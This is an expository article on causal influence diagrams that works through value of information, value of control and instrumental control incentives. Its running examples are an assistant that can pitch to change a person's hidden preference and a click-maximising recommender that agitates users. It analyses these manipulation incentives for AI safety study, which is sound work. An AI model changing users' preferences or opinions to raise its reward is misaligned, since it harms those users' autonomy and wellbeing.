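# The value of learning a hidden human preference and the value of changing it

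## The diagrams, and a preference the agent cannot see

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision. Its nodes stand for what an agent can choose, what it is trying to achieve, and whatever else affects the outcome. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to learn and what it has reason to change. The two questions become awkward when they concern the same thing, such as the preference of the person the agent serves, which the agent usually cannot observe but may well be able to affect.

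Suppose an assistant must serve option a or b to a person who prefers one of them, but it does not know which. It is rewarded only when the option matches the person's preference. It can do better than guessing by finding out which option the person prefers, for example by asking, and serving it. It can also choose a in advance and influence the person so that they come to prefer a if they originally preferred b. Either way, the person prefers the option by the time they receive it, so an objective that counts only matches gives both strategies full credit, even though only the second changes the preference.

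Separating the value of learning a preference from the value of changing it requires a notation that distinguishes observing a variable X from affecting it. In a causal influence diagram, an arrow from X into the agent's decision means that the agent observes X, and a path of arrows from the decision to X means that the agent affects X.

### Nodes and arrows

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram as a directed graph without cycles, with three types of node. A decision node is a variable whose value the agent chooses. A utility node is a number the agent tries to make large, and if there are several, the agent maximises their sum. All other variables, such as the weather, a person's mood or what the person wants, are chance nodes, which the paper calls structure nodes.

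An arrow into a chance or utility node represents a causal relationship. If an arrow runs from X to Y, intervening to change X might also change Y, but intervening to change Y would not change X. The arrow only allows for an effect, which may be zero once the numbers are specified. A missing arrow is a stronger claim because it rules out a direct effect.

Unlike other arrows, an arrow from X to a decision node means that the agent observes X before it chooses. Such an arrow is usually called an information link, and a variable counts as observed exactly when it has one. A preference that matters but that the agent cannot see therefore has an arrow to the utility node and none to the decision. Because the diagram cannot contain cycles, there can never be an information link to a decision from something that the agent's choice there brings about.

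*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. A machine learning system recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on how physically active the user is, which the system cannot measure, so it uses the step count from a fitness tracker. In the diagram, arrows run from physical activity to the step count and to fitness, and from the recommendation to fitness. The only information link runs from the step count to the recommendation. A hidden preference corresponds to physical activity, and a person's answer to a question corresponds to the step count.

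The same paper separates the graph, which specifies only which variables may depend on which, from its parameterization, the actual probabilities and payoffs. A conclusion that follows from the graph alone therefore holds for any probabilities and payoffs, which is useful when nobody knows them. However, the graph can show only whether an agent could gain by learning or changing something, not how much it could gain.

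### Serving a or b

The assistant's problem needs three nodes. Θ (the Greek capital theta) is the latent preference, which is a or b with probability 1/2 each. A is the option that the assistant serves, and U is the payoff. The arrows are Θ → U and A → U, and there are no others. Θ has no arrow to A, because the assistant cannot see the preference, and A has no arrow to Θ, because for now nothing the assistant does can change it. The payoffs are these:

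| | Assistant serves a | Assistant serves b |
|---|---|---|
| Person prefers a | 1 | 0 |
| Person prefers b | 0 | 0.6 |

A match on a is worth more than a match on b. For example, people who prefer a might be delighted to get it, while people who prefer b merely find it pleasant. While the preference is fixed, this difference only makes the assistant more inclined to guess a. It becomes more troubling once the assistant can influence which option the person prefers.

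A policy is a rule that gives the agent's choice, possibly a random one, for each thing it might observe. This assistant observes nothing, so its policy boils down to one number p, the probability that it serves a. The expected utility of a policy is the average payoff it brings, with each case weighted by its probability. Serving a brings 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5 on average and serving b brings 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the policy p is worth

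0.5p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.2p.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Here the optimal policy is p = 1, which means the assistant always serves a. This disappoints every person who prefers b and gives an expected utility of 0.5, which is the baseline for measuring any gain from learning the preference or changing it.

Suppose the assistant believes with probability q that the person prefers a. Serving a is then worth q and serving b is worth 0.6(1 − q), and these are equal at q = 3/8. The assistant should therefore keep serving a until it is more than 62.5 per cent sure that the person prefers b. A hint that lowers q from 0.5 to 0.4 does not change what it serves.

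Adding an observation enlarges the set of policies. If the person says "a" or "b" and the assistant hears it before choosing, the diagram gains a chance node for the answer, with an arrow from Θ and an information link to A. The assistant now has four deterministic policies: always serve a, always serve b, serve what the person said, and serve the opposite. Which is best depends on how reliable the answer is, and so on the joint distribution of preferences and answers.

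### What an answer reveals

Whether one variable can carry information about another depends on what the agent already knows. The graphical test for this, d-separation, first finds every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and then checks whether the known variables block each one. Any path with at least one variable between its ends is some combination of three patterns.

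In a chain, such as Θ → answer → note, the arrows all run in one direction. Here a person's preference Θ shapes their answer, and a transcription program makes a slightly unreliable note of the answer. Someone who reads only the note learns something about the preference. Knowing the middle variable of a chain blocks the path between its ends, so an assistant that heard the answer learns nothing more about the preference from the note, which depends on the preference only through the answer.

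In a fork, one variable causes two others. The person's preference, Θ, affects both today's answer and last month's order (answer ← Θ → last order). While the preference is unknown, the order is a clue to the answer. Once the preference is known, the order adds no information about the answer, assuming nothing else links the two, so knowing the middle variable of a fork also blocks the path.

The collider, in which two causes meet in one effect, behaves in the opposite way. It blocks a path until someone observes the middle variable or something downstream of it. Suppose that half of all people are agreeable and say "a" whatever they prefer, because a is the option the assistant mentioned first, while the other half answer truthfully. The pattern is Θ → answer ← agreeableness. Agreeableness is independent of preference, so before anyone speaks, learning that a person is agreeable doesn't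 help the assistant guess what they prefer. If the person then says "a", the probability that they prefer a rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because everyone who prefers a says this and so do half of those who prefer b. If the assistant then learns that the person is agreeable, the probability falls back to 1/2, and if it learns that they are not, the probability rises to 1. Agreeableness has become informative about the preference only because the assistant heard the answer, and reading a note of the answer would have had the same effect.

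Everitt and colleagues (2021) define a set of known variables Z as blocking a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor any of its descendants is in Z. A path is also blocked if one of its ends is in Z. Z d-separates X from Y when it blocks every path between them. X and Y are then independent given Z under every parameterization of the graph. If Z leaves some path open, X and Y are dependent given Z under at least one parameterization, but may be independent under others.

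The serving problem has its own collider, A → U ← Θ. The assistant's choice alone gives no evidence about the preference, but the choice and the payoff together do. For example, if the assistant serves option a and earns nothing, it can infer that the person prefers b. It learns this too late to serve that person differently, because the payoff comes after the choice.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that information can flow both ways along a causal arrow, while influence flows only forward. Wet ground is evidence of rain, but wetting the ground with a hose does not make it rain. Similarly, an answer is evidence of the preference that caused it, but tampering with the answer does not change the preference.

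### Seeing a value and setting it

The notation for tampering is do(X = x). This intervention replaces whatever normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism in the model unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrows into X and leaves the arrows from X in place.

Setting a value can have different implications from observing it. Shachter and Heckerman use income tax as an example in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*. Being able to choose to pay no tax is good for one's disposable income, but learning that one will pay no tax is probably bad news, since the most likely explanation is a lost job. Income causes tax, so observing the tax bill gives information about income, whereas a tax bill that one sets no longer depends on income.

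The same happens with a preference and an answer. Suppose this time that the person is truthful. If the assistant sees the answer "a", it can be certain that the person prefers a, so P(Θ = a | answer = a) = 1. Now suppose a fault makes the interface register "a" whichever button the person presses. This is the intervention do(answer = a), and it leaves the probability that the person prefers a at 1/2. An assistant that did not know about the fault would wrongly be certain that the person prefers a. Setting the preference itself, however, does affect the payoff, because the arrow Θ → U remains under do(Θ = a).

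The do notation describes an intervention that changes X directly and affects everything else only through X. Real actions are seldom so limited. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate the gap with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. He meant to change only his wealth, but his wish also had an arrow to his family's safety. Anyone who reasons about an assistant that "sets" a person's preference should ask what else the assistant's action changes.

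### Functions and noise

Conditional probabilities are enough to work out expected utilities and the effects of interventions, but not what would have happened to a particular person had something been different. Suppose an assistant can phrase its question in two ways, the first leaning towards a and the second towards b, and half of the people who get each phrasing answer "a". The phrasing might be irrelevant, with half of all people saying "a" either way. Or it might determine everyone's answer, with half of all people going along with whatever it favours and the rest going against it. Both accounts fit the figures exactly, and an experiment that gave each person one phrasing at random could not distinguish them. But someone who said "a" to the first phrasing would also have said "a" to the second if the phrasing is irrelevant, and "b" if it determines the answer.

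A structural causal influence model settles such questions by specifying how each variable gets its value, not only its probabilities. Everitt and colleagues adapt it from a proposal by the statistician Philip Dawid. Every variable has a noise term, and every variable except the decision has a function that computes its value from its noise and its parents in the graph. All the randomness is in the noise. In the phrasing example, the noise term of the answer would be the type of person (always "a", always "b", conformist or contrarian), and once the type is fixed, so is the reply to either phrasing. To evaluate a counterfactual, we hold the noise at its actual values, make the intervention and recompute the variables. Everitt and colleagues use this model because they ask whether a decision matters *through* its effect on one variable, such as a user's opinions, apart from its other effects.

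The noise terms must be independent, so if a person's mood affects both what they want and how they answer, mood needs its own node in the diagram. The decision has no function until the agent picks a policy, which then becomes its function. In the serving problem, the noise term for Θ is a fair coin flip, Θ equals the result of the flip, and the function for U is the payoff table.

The results in *Agent Incentives* cover diagrams with a single decision, but an assistant that first asks and then serves makes two. One can fix in advance how the assistant will react to each answer, which leaves the question as the only decision, or treat the whole plan of asking and serving as one decision. Everitt and colleagues see drawbacks in both. The first approach assumes the agent's later behaviour is fixed, but it may change when the agent's situation changes. The second makes it impossible to tell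 whether an incentive belongs to the asking or to the serving.

### From advising a decision-maker to predicting an agent

The diagrams began as an aid for people making hard choices. In 1966 Ronald Howard, who became one of the founders of decision analysis at Stanford, defined the value of information as the gain a decision-maker can expect from learning something before choosing. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard, Matheson and colleagues, 2006), analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to put a value on information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected. There were too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree, which needs a separate branch for each. Howard and James Matheson described the method in a 1981 technical report. Interested readers had to track the report down themselves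 until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it more than twenty years later, according to *From the Guest Editor* (Horvitz, 2005).

A worked example in Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, shows the advantage of drawing observations as arrows. A regulator must ban, restrict or permit a useful chemical that may cause cancer. With no further information, the best choice is to restrict it, at an expected cost of $2.2 million. Howard and Matheson then add an arrow from the chemical's carcinogenic activity to the regulator's decision and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged. The best policy is now to permit the chemical if it is inactive, restrict it if it is moderately active and ban it if it is very active, which lowers the expected cost to $1.1 million. Perfect knowledge of the chemical's carcinogenic activity is therefore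 worth up to $1.1 million.

Decision analysts long avoided discussing causes, and Shachter and Heckerman call causality a "taboo" in their field. Their causal influence diagram only has to be correct about what decisions affect. Under that definition, an arrow between a person's preference and last month's order could point either way, provided that no decision affects either of them. Everitt and colleagues require every arrow to point from cause to effect, because most of their incentive concepts, though not the value of information, depend on it.

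Their larger change was to the purpose of the diagrams. A decision analyst draws one to help somebody choose well, whereas Everitt and colleagues "invert the perspective" and draw one to predict what a machine learning system will do if training makes it good at its objective. One of their examples is a recommender that picks posts to maximise clicks. Its designers want it to adapt to users' interests but worry that it will shift users' opinions to make clicks more predictable. The calculation is the same as the analyst's, but the result is now a forecast, which is good only to the extent that the trained system's policy is close to optimal. The working group acknowledges that limits on computation and the choice of learning algorithm also shape what a system does.

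The forecast also depends on having the right arrows. Everitt and colleagues observe that many arrows follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. The information links and the arrows into the utility are examples. But whether the diagram should have an arrow from the assistant's actions to a person's preference depends on facts about people.

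## What it is worth to observe a preference and what it is worth to set it

In the serving problem, the assistant can't see the preference or change it. To measure what it would gain from either ability, we add only that ability to the decision problem, find the assistant's best policy again, and compare the best expected utility before and after. Without either ability, the best expected utility is 0.5, which the assistant gets by always serving a.

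### Observing the preference

An observation is material if deleting its information link lowers the highest expected utility the agent can reach. Everitt and colleagues build the value of information on this idea: a variable X has value of information if it would be material once someone drew a link from X to the decision. van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, write its size as a difference between two maxima:

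value of information of X = V*(with a link from X to the decision) − V*(without that link),

where V* is the expected utility of the best policy. The probabilities and payoffs are the same in both terms. Only the set of policies differs, because the link lets the agent's choice depend on X.

With the link Θ → A, the assistant can serve a to people who prefer a and b to people who prefer b. This earns 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.8, so observing Θ is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The whole gain comes from giving b to people who prefer it, instead of an a they do not want.

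Learning a person's answer is usually worth less than learning their preference. Suppose half of all people are agreeable and say "a" whatever they prefer, while the rest answer truthfully. The assistant's best policy is to serve what the person says. Everyone who prefers a gets a, which contributes 0.5. Only the truthful half of those who prefer b get b, which contributes 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.15. The total is 0.65, compared with 0.5 from always serving a, so the answer is worth 0.15, half as much as the preference itself.

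Learning the answer is worth no more than learning Θ, whatever numbers the example uses. An assistant that knew Θ could draw a random answer with the right probabilities and act on it as it would on the real one. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) derives such rankings from the position of variables in the diagram, without numerical computation.

A lone agent never loses by observing something, since it can ignore what it sees. But an agent can lose by observing when other agents react to what it knows. In their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt and colleagues give the example of an adversary who becomes more cautious on learning that the agent is better informed. The serving problem leaves out such reactions because it treats the person as part of the environment, not as a player with a strategy.

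Decision analysts also call this quantity the value of clairvoyance and interpret it as the most that someone should pay to see X before choosing. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) notes that the difference between the two values only approximates that amount. The difference equals the amount exactly if, as Shachter and Heckerman assume, the decision-maker cares about the total payoff itself or about an increasing exponential function of it. For the assistant, the 0.3 is a gain in expected utility.

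The definition does not apply to variables downstream of the decision, because a link from one of them back to the decision would create a cycle. It applies to every other variable, whether or not the agent can see it. Everitt and colleagues (2019) suggest two ways to interpret a positive value for a variable the agent cannot see. The agent may infer the variable from what it does see, as the calorie recommender infers activity from steps. Or, if the diagram leaves something out, the agent may find a way to look, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

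### Finding information value in the graph

Suppose nobody knows the probabilities or payoffs. To test whether X could be worth observing, first draw the link from X to the decision D. Then check whether D and the agent's other observations d-separate X from every utility node that D can affect. In symbols, with Pa(D) for the observations and U_D for the utility nodes downstream of D, the condition is

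X ⊥ U_D | (Pa(D) ∪ {D}) \ {X}.

X is a nonrequisite observation if the condition holds and a requisite one if it fails. The condition covers only utility nodes that the decision can affect, because knowing more about a payoff doesn't help an agent that cannot change it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with one decision admits value of information for X if and only if X is requisite once the graph has a link from X to the decision. Here "admits" means that at least one choice of probabilities and payoffs on the graph gives observing X a positive value. The actual probabilities and payoffs may give it none.

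Θ passes the test because nothing can block the arrow Θ → U. The transcription program's note of an answer fails the test if the assistant has already heard the answer, because the note depends on the preference only through the answer, and observing the answer blocks that chain.

The "only if" half of the theorem, its soundness, means that observing a variable that fails the test has no value, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. If X is nonrequisite, then for each option and each combination of the agent's other observations, the downstream payoffs have the same distribution whatever the value of X. An option that is best when X takes one value is therefore also best when it takes another. The agent can pick some value of X, behave as if it always saw that value, and lose nothing, so it does not need the link.

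The "if" half is completeness, which means that for every variable that passes, some numbers make it valuable. Proving this takes more than showing that d-connected variables can be dependent, because the payoff might depend on X even when the best choice does not, and then observing X would be useless. The proof has to construct a problem in which observing X improves the agent's choice. In the simplest case, van Merwijk and colleagues let X be a fair coin and set the payoff to 1 if the agent's choice matches the coin and 0 if not. The agent gets 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 on average if it doesn't, so observing the coin is worth 0.5. When the only open path from X to the payoff runs through colliders, they make the agent's other observations work like an encrypted message, with X as the key needed to read it.

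Agreeableness can serve as such a key. It affects only the answer, so it is worthless to an assistant that hasn't heard the answer. Once the assistant has heard the answer, the collider Θ → answer ← agreeableness is open and agreeableness becomes requisite. But it is still worth nothing in the population described above. When the person says "a", the probability that they prefer a is 1/2 if they are agreeable and 1 if they are not. Both probabilities are above 3/8, so the assistant serves a either way. When the person says "b", they certainly prefer b.

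The graph stays the same if we replace agreeableness with contrariness. In this version, half of all people are contrary and always name the option they do not want. The assistant can't infer anything about a person's preference from the answer or the trait alone, but it can infer the preference exactly from both. Learning the trait raises the assistant's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8, so it is worth 0.3. The same graph is therefore compatible with learning the trait being worth 0 or 0.3.

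Removing the links from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram, which always allows at least one optimal policy. With several decisions, removing one link can make another observation nonrequisite, so the links have to be removed one at a time, though the final graph is the same in any order. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that the criterion remains complete with several decisions for diagrams they call soluble, in which the agent can always choose its best rule for a later decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past choices and observations satisfies this condition. Their theorem does not cover the value of remembering one's own earlier decision. That memory can pass the graphical test and still be worthless whatever numbers are assigned to the diagram. For example, if the earlier choice did not depend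 on any observation, the agent can plan to make one particular choice and has no need to look it up afterwards.

### Setting the preference

Control gives the agent a say in how X comes about. The agent chooses its policy π as before and also chooses a new function g to determine X. The new function may use only what the old one could use, which is the parents of X in the graph and the noise term of X, so control adds no arrows. For Everitt and colleagues, X has positive value of control if

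max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U, with g determining X],

and the value of control is the difference between the two sides. It cannot be negative, because g may be the function that X had already. Shachter and Heckerman describe it as the most that a decision-maker should pay a wizard to control the distribution of the variable in the best possible way.

Θ has no parents, so the wizard can do no better than fix its value. The payoff is 1 if the wizard fixes Θ at a and the assistant serves a, and 0.6 if the wizard fixes it at b and the assistant serves b. The value of control is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

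If the assistant instead observes Θ before the wizard turns up, it starts from 0.8, so control adds only 0.2. In the other order, control adds 0.5 and observing Θ then adds nothing. The total gain is 0.5 either way. The 0.3 for information can't be added to the 0.5 for control, because an assistant that sets the preference no longer needs to find out what it was.

The 0.2 that remains after observation is the gain from making the person easier to satisfy. The assistant already gives everyone what they want, but people who want b benefit less from getting it. To see what this gain depends on, let q be the probability that the person prefers a, and let a match on b be worth w, where w is at most 1.

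- Without an observation or a wizard, the assistant earns the larger of q and w(1 − q).
- If it observes Θ, it earns q + w(1 − q), so information is worth the smaller of q and w(1 − q).
- If it observes Θ and can also set it, it earns 1, so control adds (1 − q)(1 − w).

The last expression is the share of people who prefer b multiplied by how much less a match pleases them than it pleases people who prefer a. In the running example it is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. It is zero if a match pleases both groups equally or if nobody prefers b. Better information does not remove it, because an assistant that is already certain the person prefers b would still gain 0.4 by setting the preference to a.

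The value of control over a preference can be large even when the agent has no way to change that preference. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) observe in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always benefit from being able to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it could do nothing to bring that about.

### Finding control value in the graph

A variable X passes the graphical test for control if the minimal reduction has a path that follows the arrows from X to a utility node. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with one decision admits positive value of control for a variable other than the decision exactly when that variable passes this test. The path may run through the decision, because changing what an agent sees can change what it does.

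The pruning matters because the full diagram has a path from the note of an already heard answer to the payoff (note → A → U), even though control over the note is worth nothing. The assistant has no use for the note, so the minimal reduction removes the link from the note to A, which breaks the path.

Soundness follows because the agent can ignore nonrequisite observations without loss. The wizard's new function respects the graph, so the same observations remain nonrequisite after the intervention, and the agent has a best response that uses only requisite observations. If X has no forward path to utility in the pruned graph, the agent gets the same utility under that policy whichever function determines X, so it could have done as well without the wizard.

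To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct an example for each kind of path. If the path avoids the decision, they let X normally be 0 and have every variable along the path copy it, so setting X to 1 raises the utility from 0 to 1. If the path goes through the decision, they make X a switch on a signal that the agent needs. When X is 0, the signal carries no information and the agent's average utility is at most 0, but when X is 1, the agent receives the signal and gets a utility of 1.

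### Why a maximum beats an average

In the running example control is worth more than information. For any preference that has no causes in the model, control is worth at least as much as information, whatever the numbers. Let f(θ) be the best expected utility the agent can reach when the preference is θ and the agent knows it. An agent that observes the preference takes it as it comes and earns the average

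Σ P(θ) f(θ), summed over the possible values θ.

An agent that sets the preference picks the value with the highest f and earns

max f(θ).

The value of control is the maximum of f minus the starting point, and the value of information is the average of f minus the same starting point. A maximum is at least as large as an average of the same numbers, so control is worth at least as much as information. In the running example, f(a) = 1 and f(b) = 0.6, so the maximum is 1 and the average is 0.8. The two values are equal only if every preference that might occur yields the same amount once the agent knows it. If a match on b also yielded 1, observing and setting would each be worth 0.5.

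To use the same f for both agents, the argument needs the assumption that nothing in the model causes Θ. Under this assumption, learning that Θ = a and setting Θ to a leave the agent in the same position. If Θ had causes, learning its value would also give the agent evidence about them, but setting it would not.

Decision analysts isolate this step with the value of revelation, which Shachter and Heckerman credit to Ronald Howard. It is how much better off the decision-maker would be on observing that X had taken its most desirable value. Learning that the person prefers a raises the assistant's expected utility from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. Learning that they prefer b raises it only to 0.6, a gain of 0.1. The value of information is the average of these gains, 0.3. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the best revelation is always worth at least as much as information. However,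 setting X to its most desirable value may be worth less than observing that it already has that value.

Shachter and Heckerman prove that revelation and control have equal value if X has no parents or if X d-separates its parents from the payoff. The inequality therefore holds for some preferences that have causes. For example, if upbringing affects the payoff only by shaping what a person wants, setting the preference is still worth at least as much as observing it.

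### Where the two values come apart

The inequality fails for last month's order. Suppose that 80 per cent of people ordered the option they prefer and the assistant cannot see the order. If it could, it would serve each person whatever they ordered last time, and its expected utility would rise from 0.5 to 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64, so observing the order is worth 0.14. Setting the order is worth nothing, because no forward path leads from it to the payoff, and in this model changing what someone bought last month does not change what they want now. Learning that the person ordered a would raise the assistant's expected utility to 0.8, while arranging for them to have ordered a would leave it at 0.5.

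Conversely, control can have value when observation has none. Suppose a careless questionnaire author mentions option a first, so that agreeable people say "a", whereas a careful author words the form so that everyone answers truthfully. The two kinds of author are equally common. The assistant sees the final form and the person's answer. It earns 0.65 with a careless form and 0.8 with a careful one, or 0.725 on average. Learning who wrote the form would not help, since the author matters only through the wording, which the assistant already sees. Choosing a careful author would raise the average to 0.8, so control is worth 0.075.

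Everitt and colleagues (2019) draw the same distinction in a fitness tracker example. Exercise dirties gym clothes, so dirty clothes are evidence of physical activity that the step count may have missed, for example because the user took the tracker off at the gym. Observing the clothes is therefore useful, but dirtying them some other way would not make anyone fitter. Information about the tracker's designer is no use to a system that already knows the firmware, although a more skilful designer could have produced a better tracker.

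In all four of these cases the divergence is visible in the graph. It can also come from the numbers alone. Keep the graph of the serving problem and change the payoffs:

| | Assistant serves a | Assistant serves b |
|---|---|---|
| Person prefers a | 1 | 0.5 |
| Person prefers b | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Serving a now earns 0.5 more than serving b, whatever the person prefers. The assistant always serves a and gets 0.8 on average, so observing Θ is worth nothing. A wizard who set Θ to a would raise the payoff to 1, so control is worth 0.2. Information about a preference is valuable only if the preference affects which option is best, but control is valuable even if the preference only affects how good the best option is.

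The values in these examples are as follows.

| Variable | Worth of observing it | Worth of setting it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, original payoffs | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Preference, when a match on b also pays 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Preference, when serving a is always better | 0 | 0.2 |
| Last month's order, which the assistant cannot see | 0.14 | 0 |
| Author of a form that the assistant can see | 0 | 0.075 |
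| Note of an answer that the assistant has heard | 0 | 0 |

The case in which serving a is always better also bears on how far to trust the graphical tests. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that a graph can overestimate incentives. Christopher Meek had proved that d-connected variables are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and they thought his theorem could probably be adapted to incentives. An incentive would then nearly always exist where the graph permitted one.

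This looks too hopeful for the value of information. If each of the four payoffs in that case changes by any amount below 0.25, serving a is still better for everybody, so observing Θ still has exactly zero value. By contrast, if both preferences are possible on the same graph, setting Θ has zero value only if some option has the same payoff under both and no other combination has a higher payoff. Almost any change to the payoffs breaks that tie. For a hidden preference like this one, passing the graphical test is therefore fairly good evidence that control has some value and rather weaker evidence that information does.

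### Control for its effect and control for better information

The questionnaire's author and the preference both have positive value of control, but for different reasons. The assistant would gain from a better author because it would understand people better. It would gain from setting the preference because people who want a are more rewarding to serve. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues distinguish these reasons by the path from the controlled variable X to the payoff. Control is direct if a forward path from X reaches the payoff without passing through the agent's decision, even if it passes through other variables. It is indirect, or control for information, if the benefit passes through the decision, because the intervention gives the agent better information to act on. Any variable with value of control has it for at least one of these reasons.

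An information link can create value of control, as it does for last month's order. Setting the order was worthless while the assistant could not see it. Once the assistant can see it, the path order → A → U remains in the minimal reduction. A wizard could then make the order match the preference every time instead of 80 per cent of the time. This would raise the assistant's expected utility from 0.64 to 0.8, so control over the order is worth 0.16. The assistant gains only because it reads the preference more accurately, since nobody's preference changes.

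Shachter and Heckerman make a similar point about a firm that sees a sales forecast before it decides how much stock to hold. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" would not bring in any customers, and the firm would lose any information the forecast could have given it. The firm would benefit more from a forecast that tracks demand. They therefore distinguish the value of control, which includes being able to choose how a variable responds to its causes, from the value of do, which is the value of forcing the variable to its best single value regardless of its causes.

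The value of control and the value of do differ for the answers of the partly agreeable population. If the wizard makes everyone answer truthfully, the assistant's expected utility rises from 0.65 to 0.8, so control over the answer is worth 0.15. If the wizard makes everyone say "a", the assistant learns nothing and its expected utility falls back to 0.5. Forcing any other fixed answer wouldn't help either, so the value of do is zero.

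The value of do can come entirely from better information, so it is not a reliable test for direct control. Forcing the questionnaire's author to be careful is a do intervention worth 0.075, and its whole benefit is better information. It works because the answer can still vary with the preference.

A single variable can give both reasons at once. Suppose the assistant sees last month's order, and people who ordered item a still have some left, so another a is worth less to them. The order is then a clue to the preference and also affects today's payoff directly. An assistant that controlled past orders would have to trade off learning what people want against leaving them with the right supplies.

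## When the agent's own action can change the preference

Real agents have no wizard to change a preference for them, so a high value of control over the preference is not enough to predict that they will try to change it. Whether they try also depends on what their own actions can affect.

Suppose the assistant gets a third action, serving a with a sales pitch. The pitch has no effect on people who already prefer a, but half of those who prefer b are persuadable and come to prefer a before they receive it. The payoffs are the same as before and depend on Θ1, the person's preference when the option arrives. Serving a without the pitch still earns 0.5, and serving b earns 0.3. After a pitch, three quarters of people prefer a, so pitching earns 0.75 and is the best policy.

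Only the assistant's list of actions has changed; its objective is the same. Shachter and Heckerman define causes relative to a set of decisions for a similar reason. In their medical example, a patient's genotype has no cause with respect to the choice of treatment, but it has one once gene therapy is an option.

### An incentive that requires a means

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues combine usefulness and ability in the instrumental control incentive. Let pa stand for what the agent has observed when it chooses. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy,

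E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

for some alternative action d. The right-hand side is the expected utility the agent actually gets. The left-hand side is what it would get if X took the value that d would have given it, while everything else still followed from the agent's actual choice. U_{X_d} is a nested counterfactual, because the question of what X would have been under d sits inside the question of what U would then have been.

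To calculate it, let d be serving a plainly, without a pitch. The assistant actually pitches, so a persuadable person comes to prefer a and the payoff is 1. Under d, this person would still have preferred b. If the assistant's actual choice stays the same but the preference goes back to b, the person receives an a they do not want, and the payoff is 0. The pitch doesn't change anyone else's preference, so their payoffs stay the same. Persuadable people are a quarter of the population, so the average falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The two sides differ, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on Θ1.

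In their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt and colleagues suggest a more intuitive reading, in which we imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the choice in the first copy affects utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. For the assistant, the first copy determines whether the person hears a pitch, and the second determines which option arrives.

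### Posts, opinions and clicks

The click-maximising recommender in *Agent Incentives* has the same structure. It chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The user's later, influenced opinions depend on the original opinions and the posts, and the clicks depend on the influenced opinions and the posts. The recommender would benefit from controlling the original opinions or the model of them, but its posts can change neither. They can change the influenced opinions, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case posts that stir up emotion would earn more clicks.

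Some made-up click rates show what the nested counterfactual separates. Suppose political posts make the user agitated and apolitical posts leave the user calm.

| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Political posts | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Apolitical posts would leave the user calm and get a click rate of 0.5, while political posts would agitate the user and get 0.6. The recommender therefore shows the political posts, although apolitical posts would get more clicks from a user in either mood. If the user saw the political posts but kept the opinions that apolitical posts would have left them with, the rate would be 0.4. Political posts therefore gain 0.2 by changing opinions and lose 0.1 in other ways. An experiment that compared only the overall click rates would find a gain of 0.1 but would not show that all of it comes from changing the user.

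Statisticians call the part of an effect that runs through a particular variable a natural indirect effect. An instrumental control incentive exists when some alternative action gives this part a nonzero average under every optimal policy.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If the decision has no path to X, choosing d instead would leave X unchanged. If X has no path to utility, changing X leaves utility unchanged. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no incentive. If the whole path exists, each variable on it can be set to copy the one before, so that utility equals the agent's choice of 0 or 1. The agent chooses 1 and gets 1, but would get 0 if X had the value it takes when the agent chooses 0.

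Unlike the test for value of control, this test does not require pruning useless observations, because a path that leaves the decision cannot return to it. For the same reason, an instrumental control incentive in a one-decision problem can never be control for better information, which needs a path from X back into the decision. The assistant can have an incentive to change Θ1 only because of its effect on the payoff. Control for information becomes possible when a second decision follows, as when an assistant asks before it serves.

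### Reasons to leave a preference alone

The definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ, so an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a preference even when its best option is to leave that preference unchanged.

Suppose the pitch is so irritating that it makes half of the people who prefer *a* switch to *b*, and nobody switches the other way. Pitching now earns 0.25, so the assistant serves *a* without the pitch and earns 0.5. If it did this but the person's preference were what it would have been after the pitch, it would earn 0.25. The inequality holds, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on Θ1, which is a reason not to pitch.

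An instrumental control incentive can exist even when value of control is zero. If everyone already prefers a, the assistant earns 1 and a wizard can't improve on that, but the irritating pitch would still lower the payoff to 0.5. Everitt and colleagues call the instrumental control incentive a refinement of value of control. This is right for the graphs, since any variable that passes the test for the incentive also passes the test for value of control. With actual numbers, however, an agent's influence on a variable may be able to lower its payoff even when more control wouldn't raise it.

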